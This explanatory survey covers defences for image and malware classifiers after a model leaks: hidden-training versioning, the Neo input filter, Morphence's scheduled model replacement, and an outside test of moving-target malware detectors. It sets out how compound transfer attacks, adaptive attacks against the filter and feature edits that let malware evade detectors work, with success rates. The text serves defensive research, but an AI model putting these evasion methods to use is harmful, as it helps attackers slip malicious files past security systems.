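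The linear model shows why extra versions help. If an attacker averages the gradients of k old versions with different seeds, the learned part keeps its full length a, while the inherited part shrinks from b to about b/√k. The alignment with the new version's gradient is then

cos θ ≈ a² / √((a² + b²/k)(a² + b²))

With a = 1 and b = 2, as in the earlier example, this gives the following values.

| Old versions the attacker holds | Alignment with the new version | Length of change needed to bring a score of 1 to zero |
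|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The first few stolen versions help the attacker most, and stealing more never reveals the new version's own inherited part. But if the owner changes only the seed, the learned part stays open to ensemble attacks, as in the tests on Magika. For better protection, the owner has to change what each version learns.

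### Training each version on different irrelevant images

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* describes a method called hidden training, which needs no new task data or architecture. For each version, the owner adds a different secret batch of artificial images to the training set. The owner gives every image in the batch the label of one class they want to protect because attackers are likely to target it.

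The artificial images are designed to have nearly identical features. The owner trains an ordinary model on the task and looks at the features it computes for real images of each class. The owner picks a point at the edge of one class's cluster of features and multiplies its features by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves it away from the real images. The owner then takes 2,000 images from a public image generator and alters each one, regardless of how it ends up looking, until the ordinary model computes features close to the chosen point. Finally, the owner trains a new model from scratch on the real data plus some of these altered images. The number added is usually 20% of the number of real images in the protected class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

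Using one point per class concentrates the effect. The new model has to assign an otherwise empty region of feature space to the protected class, which bends that class's boundary in a direction specific to this version. Pictures scattered over many points would pull the boundary in several directions, and these pulls would partly cancel out.

The researchers expected points far from the earlier ones to give the most distinct versions, but three measures of distance failed to predict which versions would share attacks, so they choose versions by trial. The owner trains a pool of 50 candidates, each with its own point. When a version leaks, the owner makes PGD attacks on all the leaked versions together, tests the attacks on every remaining candidate, and deploys the one they fool least often. The search is greedy, picking the best next version without planning for later ones.

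### A bound for straight-line classifiers

The method's theory covers linear support vector machines with two input features, which separate two groups of points with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. Adding one hidden point to a group extends that group's outline, so the owner can tilt or shift the line by choosing where to put the point.

In the example, the training points fill two discs of radius 1, centred 100 units to the left and right of a vertical axis, and no input lies more than 30 units above or below the centre. The true classes divide along the axis except in a strip 0.1 wide on each side, where the labels are swapped. Every straight line therefore gets some inputs wrong. The attackable region of a version is the set of inputs that belong to the negative class but that this version calls positive. The compound transfer rate is an area:

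compound rate = area of the new region that overlaps old regions / total area of the old regions

Two mirror-image lines can have attackable regions that don't overlap, so the second version resists every attack made on the first. If the hidden points were random, they would land on the same side half the time and give similar lines. From version 3 onwards, each line runs parallel to one of the first two but is shifted to make its attackable region smaller. The bound is the highest compound rate in the sequence.

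| Length of the sequence | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound stated in the main text | 0 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 | not given |
| Bound calculated in the proof | 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The two rows are inconsistent, and the proof's formula supports the second. That formula's bound approaches 0.5 as the sequence grows. The proof spaces the lines evenly over a fixed range, so the owner would have to know the number of versions in advance, but the search described in the text does not require this.

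A more serious limitation is that the bound assumes an attacker who picks at random among the inputs that fool at least one old version. In the proof, every input that fools an odd-numbered version also fools the previous odd-numbered one. In a sequence of eight versions, an attacker who faces version 7 and chooses at random succeeds 17% of the time. An attacker who notices the alternating pattern and uses only inputs that fooled version 5 succeeds 66% of the time, well above the supposed limit of 37%.

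Based on the same theory, the researchers expect changing the seed to help little, because a support vector machine reaches the same line whatever its starting weights. But deep networks trained from different seeds differ, so for them the case against relying on seeds has to come from experiments.

### Eight versions of three image classifiers

The experiments used sequences of eight versions for CIFAR-10, for photographs of seven types of skin lesion, and for faces of 1,283 people. Hidden training changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points, and accuracy rose on the skin photographs. All the attacks targeted the protected class.

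Directional transfer between versions averaged 19% for CIFAR-10, 13% for skin lesions and 2% for faces. It showed no clear trend along the sequence, so an attacker would gain nothing by using the newest stolen version instead of the oldest.

The compound attack was far more effective. For each new version, the researchers used all the earlier versions to make 1,000 examples, keeping only those that fooled at least one of them. They also tested a cautious attacker, who submits an example only if it fools every earlier version, and an input filter meant to recognize attacks made on leaked models. The table gives the success rates for CIFAR-10.

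| Version attacked | Fooled at least one old version | Fooled all old versions | First attacker, with filter | Cautious attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 8 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

The later versions do not seem to be inherently weaker, since directional transfer stayed flat. Most of the rise must come from what the attacker learns by combining models. If the attacker instead made a separate example on each of the seven old versions, and each had an independent 19% chance of working on version 8, at least one would work 77% of the time (1 − 0.81⁷). The compound attack did about as well with a single image.

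On CIFAR-10, hidden-trained versions still resisted the compound attack better than versions that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the training data. Hidden training also beat randomly chosen hidden images and TRS, which trains a fixed set of models together so that their input gradients differ. With TRS, the number of versions must be chosen beforehand, and one pass through the data took over 100 minutes for eight models, compared with 29 minutes for all 50 hidden-trained candidates. The ranking was the same with two other attacks and with a VGG network.

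These figures cover one protected class. When the researchers protected three, the compound attack on version 8 succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 27% with it. An owner who cannot guess which wrong label an attacker wants would have to protect every class, and the researchers describe training enough candidates for that as a heavy burden. They did not test the method on ImageNet for the same reason.

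### Filtering out attacks that fit an old version too well

The input filter comes from Neo, an earlier system that Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) present in *Post-breach Recovery*. Neo is built on a different assumption, that old attacks will still work on a new version. In tests with the filter off, attacks made on leaked versions fooled the next one 86.6% of the time on average. Neo relies on the fact that an attack tuned to an old model usually suits that model better than its successor.

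Each version trains on the real data plus a separate batch of randomly chosen artificial images for every class. When an input arrives, the new version assigns it a label. Neo then computes the loss for that label on the new version and on every leaked one, and takes

Δ = largest value of (new version's loss − leaked version's loss)

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives the label. Suppose the leaked version gives an altered image a 99.9% probability of being a dog and the new version gives it 30%, which can still be the highest probability among ten classes. The losses are 0.001 and 1.204, so Δ is about 1.2. An ordinary dog image to which the two versions give probabilities of 95% and 93% has a Δ of 0.02. Neo rejects any input whose Δ is above a threshold. The owner sets the threshold by choosing what share of ordinary inputs Neo will also reject.

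With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks after one leak. It is less effective when the attacker combines leaked versions, because an example made to work on seven models fits each one less closely. On CIFAR-10, the average Δ of PGD examples fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven, and the filter's success rate fell to 81%.

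Shan and colleagues measure a defence by its "number of breaches recoverable", the number of leaks it can withstand before attacks on the next version succeed more than 20% of the time. The table compares Neo with methods they adapted from other defences, all against PGD attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skin lesions | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| TRS | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
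| Each model trained on attacks made on the others | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The same, with varied architectures | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Trapdoors, planted weaknesses that leave a recognizable trace in attacks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack and a variant of it, Neo lasted about 9 to 11 breaches. The paper's introduction reports less than one breach for the ensemble methods, but only TRS scored that low on every task. The other ensemble methods usually withstood one breach and failed at the second.

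Neo rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, which is a considerable drawback. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then out of a million inputs Neo would reject about 995 attacks and 49,950 harmless images, so only 2% of the rejected inputs would be attacks. With a threshold that rejected no ordinary inputs, Neo could recover from about four breaches.

The filter also has to run every leaked model on every input. After seven breaches, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5, and classifying an ImageNet image took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. Because the old models sit on the same server as the new one, an attacker who first breaks in after several breaches gets all of them.

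### Two estimates of how long the filter lasts

The results for hidden training can be used to check Neo's figures. By Neo's 20% standard, carefully chosen versions without a filter recover from one breach, since attacks succeed 7% of the time on version 2 and 26% on version 3. With the filter, they recover from about four. Neo supposedly recovers from seven, even though its artificial images are chosen at random.

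*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* also tested random choice. At version 8, after seven leaks, attacks succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56% with it. In Neo's own evaluation, they succeeded about 20% of the time after seven leaks. The gap is surprising because the studies shared several researchers and both used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and PGD. However, the later study added artificial images to one class instead of all ten, and trained each network for 20 epochs instead of 100. Either change could make the versions more alike and give the filter less to detect. When the later study protected three classes, the rate for random choice with the filter fell from 56% to 49%, which fits the first explanation. Because the results depend this much on the set-up, it is hard to describe the defence with a single number of breaches.

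### Attackers who know about the filter

Stronger attacks work better against an ordinary update but worse against Neo, because they fit the leaked model more closely. Neo could recover from more breaches as PGD's perturbation budget and number of steps increased.

Shan and colleagues therefore tried attacks designed to fit the old versions less closely. They assumed the attacker knew the whole method and had the same image generator and 10% of the original training data, but did not know which artificial images each version was trained on.

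Randomly resizing the images or blanking out pixels during the search reduced the number of breaches Neo could withstand by at most one. Stopping the search before the old models reached full confidence in the wrong label also reduced it by at most one. The resulting examples were harder to detect but often failed to fool the new version. In one test, the attacker moved each example away from the point where the old model's loss was lowest, to a point chosen to match the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of these examples fooled the new version, and 37% of those that did got past the filter. The overall success rate was therefore at most 13%, which is below the 20% limit but many times the rate for ordinary PGD after one breach.

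Another approach was to change the stolen models before attacking them. Setting 30% of their weights to zero and retraining them on the attacker's small dataset reduced the number of recoverable breaches to about 5.5. Beyond 30%, the altered models became so unlike the real versions that the attacks stopped transferring. The largest reduction came from training the stolen models to forget the generator's images and then adding new ones. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the number from 7.1 to 5.4 for Neo, but on the skin photographs it made the attack less effective.

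None of these attacks broke Neo outright, but its designers ran the tests themselves, and they write that stronger adaptive attacks probably exist. There is good reason to take this seriously, because several other defences that detect attacks failed once outsiders designed attacks specifically for them.

### Replacing the models on a schedule

An owner who replaces a model only after a leak may not notice the leak. A moving-target defence instead replaces its models regularly. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) used a pool of ten models and replaced the whole pool after 1,000 queries.

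Every model in every pool is a fork of one base model, like the forked models used in cars. Each copy trains on images shifted or rotated in a different way, and at least half of the copies also get adversarial training. A detector estimates how unusual each input is and sends suspicious ones to the adversarially trained copies and the rest to the others. The system returns the most confident prediction from the chosen group.

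To see what the different training images contributed, Amich and colleagues left out the adversarial training and measured untargeted transfer between copies in one pool.

| Attack and dataset | All copies retrained on the same images | Each copy retrained on different images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 88% | 80% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 86% |
| SPSA, MNIST | 52% | 40% |
| SPSA, CIFAR-10 | 84% | 78% |

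These rates are high partly because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Still, shifting and rotating the images lowered them by only 6 to 12 points. Adding more noise to the weights generally lowered transfer further, but too much left a copy that retraining could not repair.

Amich and colleagues also ran a replay test. The attacker made SPSA examples by querying the first pool, and the researchers then tried the successful ones on the next four pools. On average, about 13% still worked on MNIST and 79% on CIFAR-10. Every pool comes from the same base model, not from the previous pool, so the pools are exchangeable and the rate should not decline from the second to the fifth.

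The CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates how well the attack survived. With its detector at one setting, the finished system misclassified 17% of ordinary images and 30% of those altered by SPSA, and the count of successful attacks includes every misclassified image. More than half of the "successes" could therefore be ordinary mistakes. If all of those mistakes recurred in the later pools, then

share of real attacks still working = (0.79 × 30 − 17) / (30 − 17) ≈ 52%

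This is a rough estimate, but it is still four times the MNIST rate, where ordinary mistakes hardly matter.

Much of the system's strength came from the adversarially trained copies, not from replacing models. An earlier version of Morphence had the same kind of pool but no detector, and it sent almost all PGD examples to copies without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it classified 10% of these examples correctly, no better than the undefended base model. Adding the detector raised this to 28%, or to 52% with a stricter threshold that also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83% to 79%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the earlier version classified 41% to 45% correctly, compared with 1% for the base model, probably because this attack's examples only just cross the base model's decision boundary.

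### An outside test on malware detectors

Independent researchers should test whether scheduled movement helps against attackers who adapt to it. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tests four designs: DeepMTD, which uses the forks described earlier; the first version of Morphence; and MTDeep and StratDef, which choose among different models at random. The tests used two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs.

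The weaker attacker sees only the verdicts, "malware" or "harmless", and does not know that the target model changes. The attacker submits up to about 1,500 files, records the verdicts, and trains a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine to reproduce them. The attacker then alters the features of a malicious file until at least three of the four models classify it as harmless. This is a compound attack that uses the attacker's own substitute models instead of stolen versions.

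| Dataset | Average evasion, all transfer attacks | Highest evasion, all transfer attacks | Average evasion, direct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96% | 72% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50% | 96% | 90% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 13% | 42% | 69% |

The averages include a few static defences that Rashid and Such tested for comparison. The first two columns count only files that had already fooled the substitute models, so their figures are close to transfer rates. In the last column, the attacker uses no substitutes and keeps adding features from harmless files, or removing features where the dataset allows it, until the detector classifies the file as harmless.

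The Windows rates are lower partly because the attacker could only add features there. The attacker needed few queries on the Android collections, where attacks using substitutes trained on just two files of each kind already had evasion rates of around 40%. Most of the moving defences did no better than a single neural network with adversarial training.

Rashid and Such also submitted each successful file 100 times, and it worked every time against DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep. The Morphence result may be weak evidence about renewal, because 100 submissions fit easily within one pool's budget of 1,000 queries. MTDeep can choose a different model for each query, so its result suggests that the models it used shared the same weaknesses.

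StratDef, which selects its models partly for their differences, was the exception. After a file had fooled it once, repeated attempts with that file succeeded 95% of the time for DREBIN, 65% for AndroZoo and 53% for the Windows programs. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1% of the transferred attacks fooled it at all, but attackers who queried it directly still succeeded. Rashid and Such altered only lists of features. They ruled out changes that would obviously break a program, but did not build and run the altered malware.
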